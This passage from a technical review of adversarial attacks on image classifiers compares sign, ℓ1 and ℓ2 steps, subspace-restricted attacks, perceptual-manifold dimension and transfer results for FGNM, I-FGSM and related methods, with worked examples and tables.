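The construction for ℓ2 does not carry over to ℓ∞, because a rotated axis may change some pixels more than the budget allows. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) solved this with regular Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and each sum to √k, where k is the number of rows. Combining the rows with the signs of the gradient gives k orthogonal sign vectors, each of which agrees with sign(g) on more than half of the coordinates (62.5% for k = 16). The gradient's weight may be spread unevenly across the coordinates,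 so the method first shuffles them at random.

In this version, how the gradient is distributed over pixels does matter. Each sign vector gains ε‖g‖1/√k on average, so about (ε‖g‖1/γ)² of them reach the required γ. Dividing this count by the ℓ2 count for the same ε gives (‖g‖1/‖g‖2)², which is PR1. A more evenly spread gradient therefore gives the ℓ∞ attacker proportionally more directions, as long as neither count reaches d.

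Researchers have since used the count to evaluate defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trained groups of networks so that their gradients pointed in different directions, and found fewer orthogonal adversarial directions in these groups than in groups trained normally.

### How many dimensions does an attack need?

An attacker may have access to only part of the input, such as one of several sensors. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how much this restriction reduces an attack's success. For each image they drew a random subspace V of the input space, picking random pixel values in some experiments and random orthogonal directions in others. They ran PGD with every perturbation confined to V and recorded how often the network misclassified the result. The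 networks were a small convolutional network for digits, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, all without adversarial training.

Success depended almost entirely on one quantity,

ε·(dim V/d)^(1/q),

where q is the exponent of the dual norm. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against this quantity and not against ε, the curves for subspaces of different sizes nearly coincided. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so an attacker who controls a hundredth of the pixel values needs a hundred times the budget. For ℓ2, q is 2 and ten times the budget is enough. At a fixed budget, success fell substantially only when V had less than about a tenth of the dimensions. These undefended networks probably fail at budgets so small that the attacker can afford to lose most of the first-order gain.

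A linear classifier with weights w explains the formula. If the attacker can change only the coordinates in a set S, the largest gain is ε‖w_S‖q, where w_S contains the weights in S. If S is a random fraction r of the coordinates, it contains on average a fraction r of Σ|wᵢ|^q, and taking the q-th root gives ‖w_S‖q ≈ r^(1/q)·‖w‖q. Godfrey and colleagues regard the formula's close match with deep networks as further evidence that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in high dimension.

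Gradient concentration affects how well this average describes a single attack. If a CIFAR-10 gradient is concentrated in 30 equal entries, a random tenth of the coordinates contains three of them on average, but about 4% of draws contain none, and the attack then gains almost nothing. For a Gaussian gradient, the ℓ∞ gain from a random tenth varies by only about 4% between draws. The ℓ1 attack is an extreme case because its gain depends only on the single largest entry. For ℓ1, the formula has an exponent of zero, so it predicts that the size of V does not matter, but the ℓ1 experiments departed from this prediction.

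The experimenter chooses the dimension of V, so it is not a property of the gradient, and a random V is a poor choice for an attacker. The line along the gradient has one dimension and contains the best ℓ2 step, whatever PR1 is. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a well-chosen subspace for defence. It computes a small set of adversarial directions at each input from the network's parameters, and penalises the network's response to them. This takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, 8.7 times less than adversarial training with 40 steps. The resulting networks were as robust as those from 40-step training for relative ℓ2 budgets up to 0.012, but less robust for larger ones.

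### How large is the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) apply the participation ratio to images instead of gradients. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, such as cats, as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the covariance matrix of many samples. Its eigenvalues λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, and they measure the manifold's dimension as (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ². This is the physicists' formula with variances in place of squared amplitudes. Unlike PR1, it does not change when the axes rotate.

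For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the gap explains adversarial examples, since if the inputs that a network takes for cats nearly fill the space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

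Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust a network was against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifold tended to be, and the further a random image was from that manifold. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250. In one network that resisted 71% of attacks, the classes horse, dog and deer had dimensions between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like the animals. Samples from high-dimensional classes looked like noise.

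The sampling method affects the figure for undefended networks. Such a network passes the threshold after a small change to the starting image, so the samples remain close to uniform noise, which has equal variance in every direction. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, sampling error would lower the measured dimension of uniform noise only from 3,072 to about 3,063, which is close to the 3,060 they report. The short distance from noise to a confident prediction is a real finding, but the measured dimension adds little to it. The lower values for robust networks are more informative, because those samples had to move far enough to lose most of their resemblance to noise. They still show only a correlation, since adversarial training could change both the dimension and the robustness without one causing the other.

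None of these dimensions can be used in place of PR1. A CIFAR-10 classifier that uses only one pixel value has a PR1 of 1 at every input. The inputs it assigns to a class can vary freely in the other 3,071 values, so its perceptual manifold has a dimension of at least 3,071. A linear classifier that weights all values equally has a perceptual manifold of almost the same dimension, but its PR1 is 3,072. The dimension of the photographs would be about 10 in both cases, because it does not depend on the classifier.

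## How does the best direction change across the whole family of norms?

The gradient-sign and normalised-gradient steps are the p = ∞ and p = 2 cases of the general ℓp step that follows from Hölder's inequality:

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Dividing by ‖g‖q scales every coordinate equally, so p affects the direction only through the exponent q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1). Suppose one gradient entry is four times as large as another. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so the step changes both coordinates by the same amount. At p = 3 it changes the first coordinate twice as much as the second, at p = 2 four times as much, at p = 1.5 sixteen times and at p = 1.1 about a million times. As p rises, the step therefore depends less on the sizes of the gradient entries, until only their signs matter, and as p falls towards 1, the step concentrates on the coordinate with the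 largest gradient entry.

The table shows this for g = (4, −2, 1, 1), with each step scaled so that its largest change is 1. The last column gives the angle for a gradient with 3,072 independent Gaussian entries.

| p | Exponent q − 1 | Scaled step | Cosine with the ℓ2 step | Angle | Angle, Gaussian gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.853 | 31.5° | 37° |
| 11 | 0.1 | (1, −0.93, 0.87, 0.87) | 0.881 | 28.2° | 32° |
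| 4 | 0.33 | (1, −0.79, 0.63, 0.63) | 0.938 | 20.3° | 22° |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0° | 0° |
| 1.5 | 2 | (1, −0.25, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.953 | 17.6° | 23° |
| 1.25 | 4 | (1, −0.06, 0.004, 0.004) | 0.879 | 28.4° | 51° |
| 1 | ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.853 | 31.5° | 86° |

For large p, the step changes all input coordinates by almost the same amount, except those with the tiniest gradient entries, which is why Mehouachi and Jabari compare its scaling factor to a high-pass filter. At p = 32, a coordinate whose gradient entry is a billionth the size of the largest still changes about half as much as the coordinate with the largest entry. At p = 4, it changes a thousandth as much.

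Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the two ends of the family, the best step is not always unique. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the full set of best steps when a gradient entry is zero (under ℓ∞) or when the largest entries tie (under ℓ1). The best step can also change abruptly under these norms. A sign step reverses a coordinate when its gradient entry crosses zero, and an ℓ1 step moves its whole budget to another pixel when that pixel's entry becomes the largest. For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, the ball has no flat faces, so a non-zero gradient has only one best step, which changes continuously with the gradient.

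The formula can also describe the best perturbation when the loss is curved. If the loss is convex over the ball, it reaches its maximum on the boundary. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the maximiser δ* then satisfies the same equation, with g as the gradient at x + δ* instead of x. An attacker can look for δ* by applying the formula repeatedly and recomputing the gradient at each new point. Starting from δ = 0, the first application gives the ordinary one-step attack. For ℓ2, they prove that this procedure converges if 2ε times the largest curvature in the ball is less than ‖g‖2. For p above 2, their analysis also requires every gradient entry to stay away from zero, because |gᵢ|^(q−1) is infinitely steep at zero.

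### Why the angle grows on both sides of p = 2

Let S(r) = Σ|gᵢ|^r. The inner product of g with the ℓp step is proportional to S(q), and the two lengths are proportional to √S(2) and √S(2q − 2). The cosine between the ℓ2 and ℓp steps is therefore

cos θ₂,p = S(q)/√(S(2)·S(2q − 2)).

At p = ∞, q is 1 and S(0) counts the coordinates, which gives the formula for θ from before.

Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the angle grows with p above 2. Their proof uses the function φ(r) = ln S(r), whose derivative is

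φ′(r) = Σ|gᵢ|^r·ln|gᵢ| / S(r).

This is a weighted average of the values ln|gᵢ|, with weights proportional to |gᵢ|^r. Raising r shifts weight towards the larger entries, so the average cannot fall. (Formally, the derivative of φ′ is the variance of ln|gᵢ| under these weights, and a variance is never negative.)

Taking the logarithm of the cosine gives φ(q) − ½φ(2) − ½φ(2q − 2), and its derivative with respect to q is

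φ′(q) − φ′(2q − 2).

When p is above 2, q is below 2, so 2q − 2 is smaller than q and the derivative is positive or zero. The cosine therefore rises with q. As p increases from 2 to ∞, q falls, so the cosine falls and the angle grows.

Mehouachi and Jabari leave norms with p below 2 to future work, but the same derivative applies to them. When p is below 2, q is above 2, so 2q − 2 is larger than q and the derivative is negative or zero. The cosine then falls as q rises, so the angle grows again as p falls from 2 to 1, except when the gradient's non-zero entries all have the same absolute value. In that case, the ℓp step points along the gradient at every p strictly between 1 and ∞.

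The same argument works for any reference norm, not just ℓ2. If two steps have exponents a and b, their cosine is S(a + b)/√(S(2a)·S(2b)), which falls as b moves away from a. The angle between the ℓp step and the sign step therefore grows steadily as p falls from ∞ to 1.

### The ℓ1 step

As p approaches 1, the cosine with the ℓ2 step approaches

‖g‖∞/‖g‖2,

provided that one entry is larger than all the others. In the example, this is 4/4.690 ≈ 0.853, exactly the cosine of the sign step. The match is a coincidence: it occurs because ‖g‖1 = 8 happens to equal √d·‖g‖∞ = 2 × 4.

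As the gradient concentrates in fewer coordinates, the ℓ2 step generally moves closer to the ℓ1 step and further from the sign step. The squared cosine between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps is 1/N_∞, where N_∞ is the effective number of coordinates based only on the largest entry, and the squared cosine between the ℓ2 and sign steps is PR1/d. If one pixel value carries nearly the whole gradient of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 step almost coincides with the ℓ1 step and makes an angle of 89.0° with the sign step. For a Gaussian gradient, the largest of the 3,072 entries is typically about 3.7 standard deviations and the gradient's length is about 55, so the ℓ2 step is 37° from the sign step and about 86° from the ℓ1 step.

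The angle between the ℓ1 and sign steps, by contrast, does not depend on the gradient. The ℓ1 step has a single non-zero coordinate, ±ε1, and the sign step changes this coordinate by ε∞ in the same direction. Their inner product is therefore ε1ε∞. Dividing it by their lengths, ε1 and ε∞√d, gives

cos θ₁,∞ = 1/√d.

The angle equals the largest possible θ, 89.0° for a CIFAR-10 image, whenever no gradient entry is zero and no two entries tie for the largest.

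The ℓ2 step cannot be close to both the ℓ1 step and the sign step, because the angle between two directions is never more than the sum of their angles with a third. On CIFAR-10, its angles with those two steps must add up to at least 89.0°. If one entry of the gradient is 56 times as large as each of the others, which are all equal, the ℓ2 step is 44.5° from both.

### The entropy gap

The exact cosine is awkward to invert if one wants to find the p that gives a particular angle. Mehouachi and Jabari need this to choose p during adversarial training, so they approximate the cosine near p = ∞, where q is only slightly above 1:

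cos θ₂,p ≈ cos θ·(1 + (q − 1)·ΔH).

The entropy gap ΔH = H_m − H is the difference between two averages of −ln ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖1 is the share of coordinate i. The plain average, H_m = −(1/d)·Σ ln ρᵢ, weights all coordinates equally, while the Shannon entropy, H = −Σρᵢ ln ρᵢ, weights each by its share.

The formula follows from the derivative in the monotonicity proof. At q = 1 that derivative is φ′(1) − φ′(0), the share-weighted average of ln|gᵢ| minus its plain average. Replacing |gᵢ| by ρᵢ subtracts the same constant from both averages, so the difference equals H_m − H. This difference is never negative, because φ′ never falls, and it is zero when all entries have the same absolute value. For a Gaussian gradient with many entries, it approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

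For the example gradient, H = 1.75·ln 2 ≈ 1.213 and H_m = 2.25·ln 2 ≈ 1.560, so the gap H_m − H is about 0.347. At q = 1.1, or p = 11, the approximation gives 0.853 × 1.0347 ≈ 0.882, while the exact cosine is 0.881. The approximation becomes less accurate as p falls. At p = 4 it gives 0.951 instead of 0.938, and at p = 3 it gives slightly more than 1, the largest value a cosine can take.

Small gradient entries are a more serious problem. If a coordinate is exactly zero, ln ρᵢ is minus infinity and the gap diverges. Adding a fifth entry of 10⁻⁹ to the example raises the gap from 0.35 to about 4.6. The approximation at q = 1.1 is then 1.11, although the exact cosine is 0.880. It overshoots because it extends a straight line from p = ∞ using the slope there, while the true cosine changes abruptly near that point. The sign step changes the fifth coordinate as much as the others, which lowers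 the cosine to 0.763, but the step at p = 11 hardly changes that coordinate.

Mehouachi and Jabari add a small constant to every |gᵢ| before computing the step, for numerical stability. Doing the same in the entropies would keep the gap finite, but each zero would contribute an amount that depends on the constant. Computing the exact cosine for several values of p is safer for gradients with many zeros.

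### How pixel limits spread an ℓ1 attack

A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but a pixel value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so the idealised ℓ1 step is usually impossible. Maini, Wong and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) that an attack that repeats the step can get stuck choosing a pixel that has already reached its limit, so they let it choose only coordinates that can still move.

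In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derived the best step that respects both the ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits. The attacker takes the coordinates in decreasing order of |gᵢ| and moves each as far as its range allows in the direction that raises the loss, until the budget runs out. The last coordinate may therefore move only part of the way.

For the example gradient g = (4, −2, 1, 1), the input x = (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2) and a budget of 1, the first value can rise by only 0.3 and the second can fall by only 0.4. The remaining 0.3 can go to either the third or the fourth value, because their gradient entries are equal. The step (0.3, −0.4, 0.3, 0) has a first-order gain of 2.3. Clipping the idealised step to the valid range gives (0.3, 0, 0, 0), which gains only 1.2 and leaves 70% of the budget unused.

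How many coordinates such a step changes depends on how far each pixel can move before it reaches 0 or 1. If pixel values are spread uniformly over that range, each can move by 0.5 on average, so the step should change about 2ε coordinates. Croce and Hein calculated an expected number of 24.7 for ε = 12, whatever the gradient's non-zero entries are. The sign step changes all 3,072 coordinates, so under the same assumption of uniform pixel values, spreading the budget over 25 coordinates instead of one reduces the angle between the two steps only from 89.0° to about 86°.

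An attack with a limited number of iterations benefits from even denser steps. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh introduced SLIDE, which changes a fixed share of the coordinates, those with the largest gradient entries, by equal amounts. It performed much better than PGD with the one-coordinate step. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at each step, then changes fewer as the best perturbation found so far becomes sparser. Towards the end, its steps change about 2ε coordinates on average, close to the theoretical figure.

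Croce and Hein compared these and other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 iterations for most attacks. ℓ1-APGD was the strongest on all but one. For example, a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks still classified 48.8% of images correctly under SLIDE but only 37.1% under ℓ1-APGD. Earlier evaluations had therefore overestimated how well classifiers resist ℓ1 attacks, partly because their attacks took poorly chosen steps.

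An explicit cap on the change to each coordinate spreads the perturbation further. Without pixel limits, the best step under an ℓ1 budget ε and a cap c changes the ε/c coordinates with the largest |gᵢ| by c each. Lowering c from ε to ε/d turns the ℓ1 step into the sign step by adding coordinates one after another. Raising p also leads to the sign step, but by making the changes to all coordinates more equal at the same time. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies such caps to ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and a third attack.

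### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Pixel limits also change the best step for p above 1. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, showed that it is

δᵢ = sign(gᵢ)·min{γᵢ, (|gᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1))},

where γᵢ is the distance that coordinate i can still move and μ is a number chosen to use up the budget. The step follows the general formula until a coordinate reaches its limit, and the other coordinates then share the budget that it cannot use. Boreiko and colleagues built this step into an attack called Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW). In each iteration, AFW computes the best allowed perturbation for the current gradient and moves the image part of the way towards it.

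One study explained a classifier's decisions by showing which small changes to a photograph would make it choose another class. On ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, ℓ1 changes left single pixels with unnatural colours, and ℓ2 changes spread into the background, so the study used p = 1.5 as a compromise. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 38% of the ℓ1.5 images realistic, compared with 34% of the ℓ2 images and 24% of the ℓ1 images.

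Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied the whole range from p = 1 to p = 2. They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets, with and without adversarial training. To make the norms comparable, they chose a budget for each network, dataset and p that reduced accuracy to a third of its value on clean images. They measured the sparsity of the perturbations with Hoyer's measure and the Gini index. They used three other measures for smoothness, meaning how little the changes to neighbouring pixels differ.

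Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but not steadily. Both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, and for adversarially trained networks this peak was the highest value in the whole range. The formula for a single step instead predicts that, without pixel limits, the ℓ1 step is always the sparsest, because Hoyer's measure of a step rises with its angle to the sign step, and that angle grows as p falls to 1.

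Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the choice of attack algorithm. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 but AFW for every larger p, because AFW does not work at p = 1 itself. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the norm, they also ran AFW at p = 1.01, where the best step should be almost the same as at p = 1. For most networks, ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels than AFW did at p = 1.01. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with the rest of the text.)

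The switch of algorithm can explain a jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01, but not why sparsity falls between p = 1.3 and p = 1.01, where AFW produced all the perturbations. One possible cause is that AFW's final perturbation is a weighted average of the best perturbations from all iterations. Near p = 1, each of these concentrates on a few coordinates, but the coordinates can differ between iterations, so the average may cover many. Numerical error may also contribute, since the exponent 1/(p − 1) is 100 at p = 1.01, and Duhme and colleagues found AFW unstable for even smaller p.

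Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near p = 1.4, so the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations lay between p = 1.3 and p = 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for most transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were higher and more variable. Sparse attacks were much harder on adversarially trained networks. With p close to 1, they had to change a large share of the pixels, and sometimes nearly the whole image.

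## What does a large angle mean for the strength of an attack?

Whether a large angle θ makes the sign step a weak attack depends on which norm limits the size of both the sign step and the normalised-gradient step.

Suppose both steps have Euclidean length L. The normalised-gradient step then gains L‖g‖2 to first order, more than any other step of that length. The sign step changes each coordinate by L/√d and gains L‖g‖1/√d, which is cos θ times the best gain. For g = (4, −2, 1, 1), the sign step achieves 85% of the best gain.

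Now suppose that both steps must fit into an ℓ∞ ball with budget ε. The sign step is the best step in this ball and gains ε‖g‖1. A step along the gradient has to shrink until its largest change is ε, so it becomes ε·g/‖g‖∞ and gains ε‖g‖2²/‖g‖∞. Its share of the sign step's gain is

‖g‖2²/(‖g‖∞·‖g‖1).

In the example, this is 22/(4 × 8) ≈ 69%. The step along the gradient moves only the first coordinate by the full ε, although the other three could also move that far.

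The angle determines the first share but not the second, which equals √(N_∞/PR1) and so also depends on the largest entry.

| Gradient with d = 3,072 | θ | Sign step's share at equal length | Gradient direction's share in the ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries equal in absolute value | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 37.1° | 80% | about 34% |
| 30 entries of 1, the rest 0.01 | 78.6° | 20% | 50% |
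| 30 equal entries, the rest tiny | 84.3° | 10% | almost 100% |

When 30 coordinates carry the gradient, the sign step puts nearly all of its Euclidean length into the other 3,042. This is wasteful under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing those coordinates doesn't reduce how far the 30 can move, so a large angle isn't an error in the sign step.

### The argument for replacing the sign

Cheng and colleagues take the opposite view. They call the angle a bias that makes sign attacks inefficient, and their argument concerns attacks with many steps. The basic one, I-FGSM, takes T sign steps that each change every coordinate by α = ε/T. To first order, the loss rises in step t by

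‖δ_t‖2·‖g_t‖2·cos(angle between δ_t and g_t).

A sign step has length α√d, and its cosine with the gradient is below 1. The Fast Gradient Non-sign Method (FGNM) of Cheng and colleagues replaces it with a multiple of the gradient that has the same length and a cosine of 1. If the gradients are about equally long along both paths, every term in the sum is at least as large as with sign steps.

The paper states that this inequality holds only "if there is no clipping", meaning that no coordinate reaches the edge of the ball. For later steps, it argues qualitatively that the clipped step should still be closer to the gradient, because clipping distorts only some coordinates while the sign function distorts all of them. But clipping also shortens the step, and the gain depends on the step's length as well as its direction.

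The inequality compares single steps of equal Euclidean length, but the budget limits the total change to each coordinate, so FGNM can lead early and still finish behind. Suppose the loss is linear with gradient (4, −2, 1, 1), and both attacks take ten steps. Each sign step moves every coordinate by 0.1ε and gains 0.8ε. Each FGNM step initially moves the coordinates by 0.171ε, 0.085ε, 0.043ε and 0.043ε and gains 0.938ε, so after five steps FGNM leads by 4.69ε to 4ε. In the sixth step its first coordinate reaches the limit, and each later step gains only 0.256ε. The sign attack overtakes FGNM in the eighth step and finishes with 8ε, the largest gain possible in the ball, against 6.56ε.

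### What the transfer results measured

Cheng and colleagues tested FGNM mainly on transfer, where the attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 29.4% of the images, and FGNM fooled it on 41.9%.

A second variant, FGNM-K, does not keep the step the same length as the sign step. It scales the gradient so that the K-th smallest entry produces a change of α and larger entries produce larger changes. With K = 120,000 out of 268,203 coordinates, more than half of the coordinates move further than in a sign step. FGNM-K fooled Inception-v4 on 48.7% of the images. Averaged over the ordinary networks, the success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher with FGNM than with I-FGSM, and 18.7 points higher with FGNM-K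 than with I-FGSM.

The paper's overall figures differ between sections. For untargeted attacks, the abstract gives an average gain of 9.5 points, while the introduction gives 11.3 for ordinary target networks and 7.0 for defended ones. For targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, the abstract gives a gain of 12.7 points against defended networks, but the results section gives 12.7 as the average gain on the surrogates themselves and 8.3 as the gain on unseen networks.

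These experiments do not test the inequality. In the main comparison, every version of the attack fooled the surrogate on at least 98.8% of the images, so success rates cannot show which version raised the surrogate's loss the most. The comparison also favoured FGNM-K, because Cheng and colleagues chose K by its success against the target networks but kept the step size of the sign attacks fixed.

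Their own measurements also suggest that the angle does not drive transfer. The table shows results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and its cosines and lengths are averages over the whole attack. The "momentum" attacks replace the current gradient with a sum of the gradients from all steps so far, usually giving earlier ones less weight.

| Attack | Cosine with the gradient | Length of the perturbation | Success against Inception-v4 |
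|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (I-FGSM) | 0.63 | 20.2 | 29.4% |
| FGNM | 0.98 | 18.5 | 41.9% |
| FGNM-K | 0.92 | 34.9 | 48.7% |
| Sign with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 0.64 | 46.1 | 55.1% |
| FGNM with momentum | 0.82 | 35.9 | 56.2% |
| FGNM-K with momentum | 0.60 | 49.5 | 59.0% |

The attack with the best transfer had the lowest cosine, and FGNM-K beat FGNM even though its steps followed the gradient less closely. Length alone does not explain the results either, since FGNM's perturbations were slightly shorter than I-FGSM's. (Cheng and colleagues give K = 12,000 alongside the lengths and cosines, apparently a typo for 120,000, which fits the measured lengths better.)

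I-FGSM and its momentum version take steps of the same size, but I-FGSM's perturbation is less than half as long, so its later steps must undo much of what the earlier ones did. Momentum prevents many of these reversals. With momentum, replacing the sign brings no noticeable gain on average in FGNM and only 3.3 points in FGNM-K.

### Curvature, repeated steps and unknown targets

Curvature can make the sign step worse than a clipped gradient step even inside the ℓ∞ ball. Suppose that moving coordinate i by an amount s in the direction of gᵢ's sign raises the loss by |gᵢ|s − 10s². The best amount is |gᵢ|/20, or ε if that is smaller. For the example gradient and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.05, 0.05), a clipped multiple of the gradient. It raises the loss by 0.45, while the sign step moves the last two coordinates too far and raises it by only 0.4.

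In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on the practical size of this effect. They attacked networks that resist many attacks, so success rates on those networks were informative. In one version of PGD, they replaced the gradient's sign with the raw gradient times a tuned constant and clipped the result after every step. Over seven steps, this version was weaker than ordinary PGD in 15 of 19 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 44.5% under this version and 43.2% under ordinary PGD. This version had moved 59% of the pixel values to their limits, compared with 87% for ordinary PGD.

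Yang and colleagues then summed the raw gradients without clipping the running total, and clipped only the copy they fed to the network. This attack, Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), matched or beat PGD in all 19 comparisons, but never by more than 1.2 points, and its lead shrank as the number of steps grew. RGD still relies partly on signs, because clipping keeps only the sign of any coordinate whose total exceeds the limit. On the CIFAR-10 network, this applied to 71% of the pixel values after seven steps. The size of the gradient entries therefore carries some useful information, but not enough to make the sign step a poor choice.

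Repeated sign steps can fail to converge, even on simple convex problems, because they overshoot the optimum. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, rewrite the sign step as a gradient step in which coordinate i has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient entry shrinks. Near a maximum along one coordinate, the sign step therefore still moves that coordinate by α, so it overshoots and has to turn back.

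Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) connect this to transfer in *The Power of Decaying Steps*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 in 37.1% of cases with two steps but in only 15.5% with twenty. Their remedy never lets a coordinate's step size increase. Adding it to the momentum attack raised success against VGG-16 from 59.4% to 67.2%, and against a vision transformer from 12.5% to 13.4%. They also multiplied the overall step size by a tuned factor of 2 to 4, so longer steps may account for part of the gain. Poor convergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since I-FGSM with ten steps still fooled the surrogate in 99.7% of cases. The perturbation may also fit the surrogate too closely.

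Uncertainty about the target network is not in itself a reason to make smaller changes. If h is the target's unknown gradient, a perturbation δ raises the target's loss by Σhᵢδᵢ to first order. When the expected value of hᵢ is positive, δᵢ = ε gives the largest expected gain, however uncertain the estimate is. The attacker should therefore improve the estimate of the gradient and take its sign.

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, fits this reasoning. They ran many attacks from the same ResNet-50 with the same budget and averaged the success rates over 13 networks and defences, including the surrogate. The benchmark leaves out FGNM but includes other alternatives to the sign:

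| Attack | What it changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing (plain sign steps) | 27.7% |
| I-FGS²M | Gives larger gradient entries larger steps | 31.4% |
| AI-FGTM | Replaces the sign with a smooth function, adds momentum | 36.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Keeps the sign, adds momentum | 38.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Replaces the sign with adaptive steps, adds momentum | 39.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Keeps the sign, adds momentum and gradients from nearby inputs | 52.7% |
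| SMI-FGRM | Rescales the gradient, averages over nearby inputs | 53.9% |
| MEF | Keeps the sign, seeks regions where the loss stays high nearby | 77.5% |

*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces SMI-FGRM, which uses the logarithms of the gradient entries, so that the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸) yields the step (1.46, 0.54) instead of (1, 1). This reduces the angle to the gradient from 45° to about 20°, yet the attack performs barely better than VMI-FGSM, which keeps the sign. Better gradient estimates helped far more than replacing the sign. Wang and colleagues also warn that many papers compare new attacks with weak baselines. Surveys such as *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) nevertheless repeat the criticism of the sign.

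The choice of surrogate matters just as much. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran the same momentum sign attack from two surrogates against four ImageNet networks. The attack succeeded in 44.0% of cases when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and in 76.0% when it was an adversarially trained network. Randomly resizing the image at each step raised the first figure to 58.6% but lowered the second to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest, as a candidate explanation, that resizing distorts both networks' gradients but averages out noise only in the ordinary network's, because the other network's gradients have little noise.

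### Three angles that are not θ

Researchers who study attacks also measure three other angles, but θ can't be inferred from them. For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient has the same direction at every input, so all three are zero, while θ can take any value its formula allows.

The first is the angle between the gradients at the clean input and at a perturbed one. It measures how quickly the gradient turns, and the training method GradAlign keeps it small. Jiang and Chen use a related measure of gradient stability to predict whether resizing will help an attack. Their predictions, fixed in advance, had the right direction of effect for seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100, where the effect was tiny.

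The second is the angle between the complete perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, measured it on CIFAR-10 to detect networks whose gradients mislead single-step attacks. The average cosine was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for one that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks during training on single-step ones. If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the full budget, these cosines would mean that 86% and 53% of the values changed in the same direction.

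The overfitted network classified 73% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. But a low cosine alone does not identify overfitting, because an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 had a cosine of 0.06. Gomes also compared the perturbations from consecutive PGD iterations and found similar results, 0.59 for the PGD-trained network and 0.06 for the overfitted one.

The third is the angle between the gradients at successive PGD steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network twice on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing, once with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Durgule then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using 20 PGD steps and a budget of 0.1. At the first step, the mean cosine was 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2.

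The network with less stable gradients was more robust. It classified 68.2% of the test images correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.2, compared with 8.4% for the other network. Durgule concludes that gradient alignment describes the path of an attack but does not measure robustness, and that the number of steps an image withstands distinguishes the networks better.

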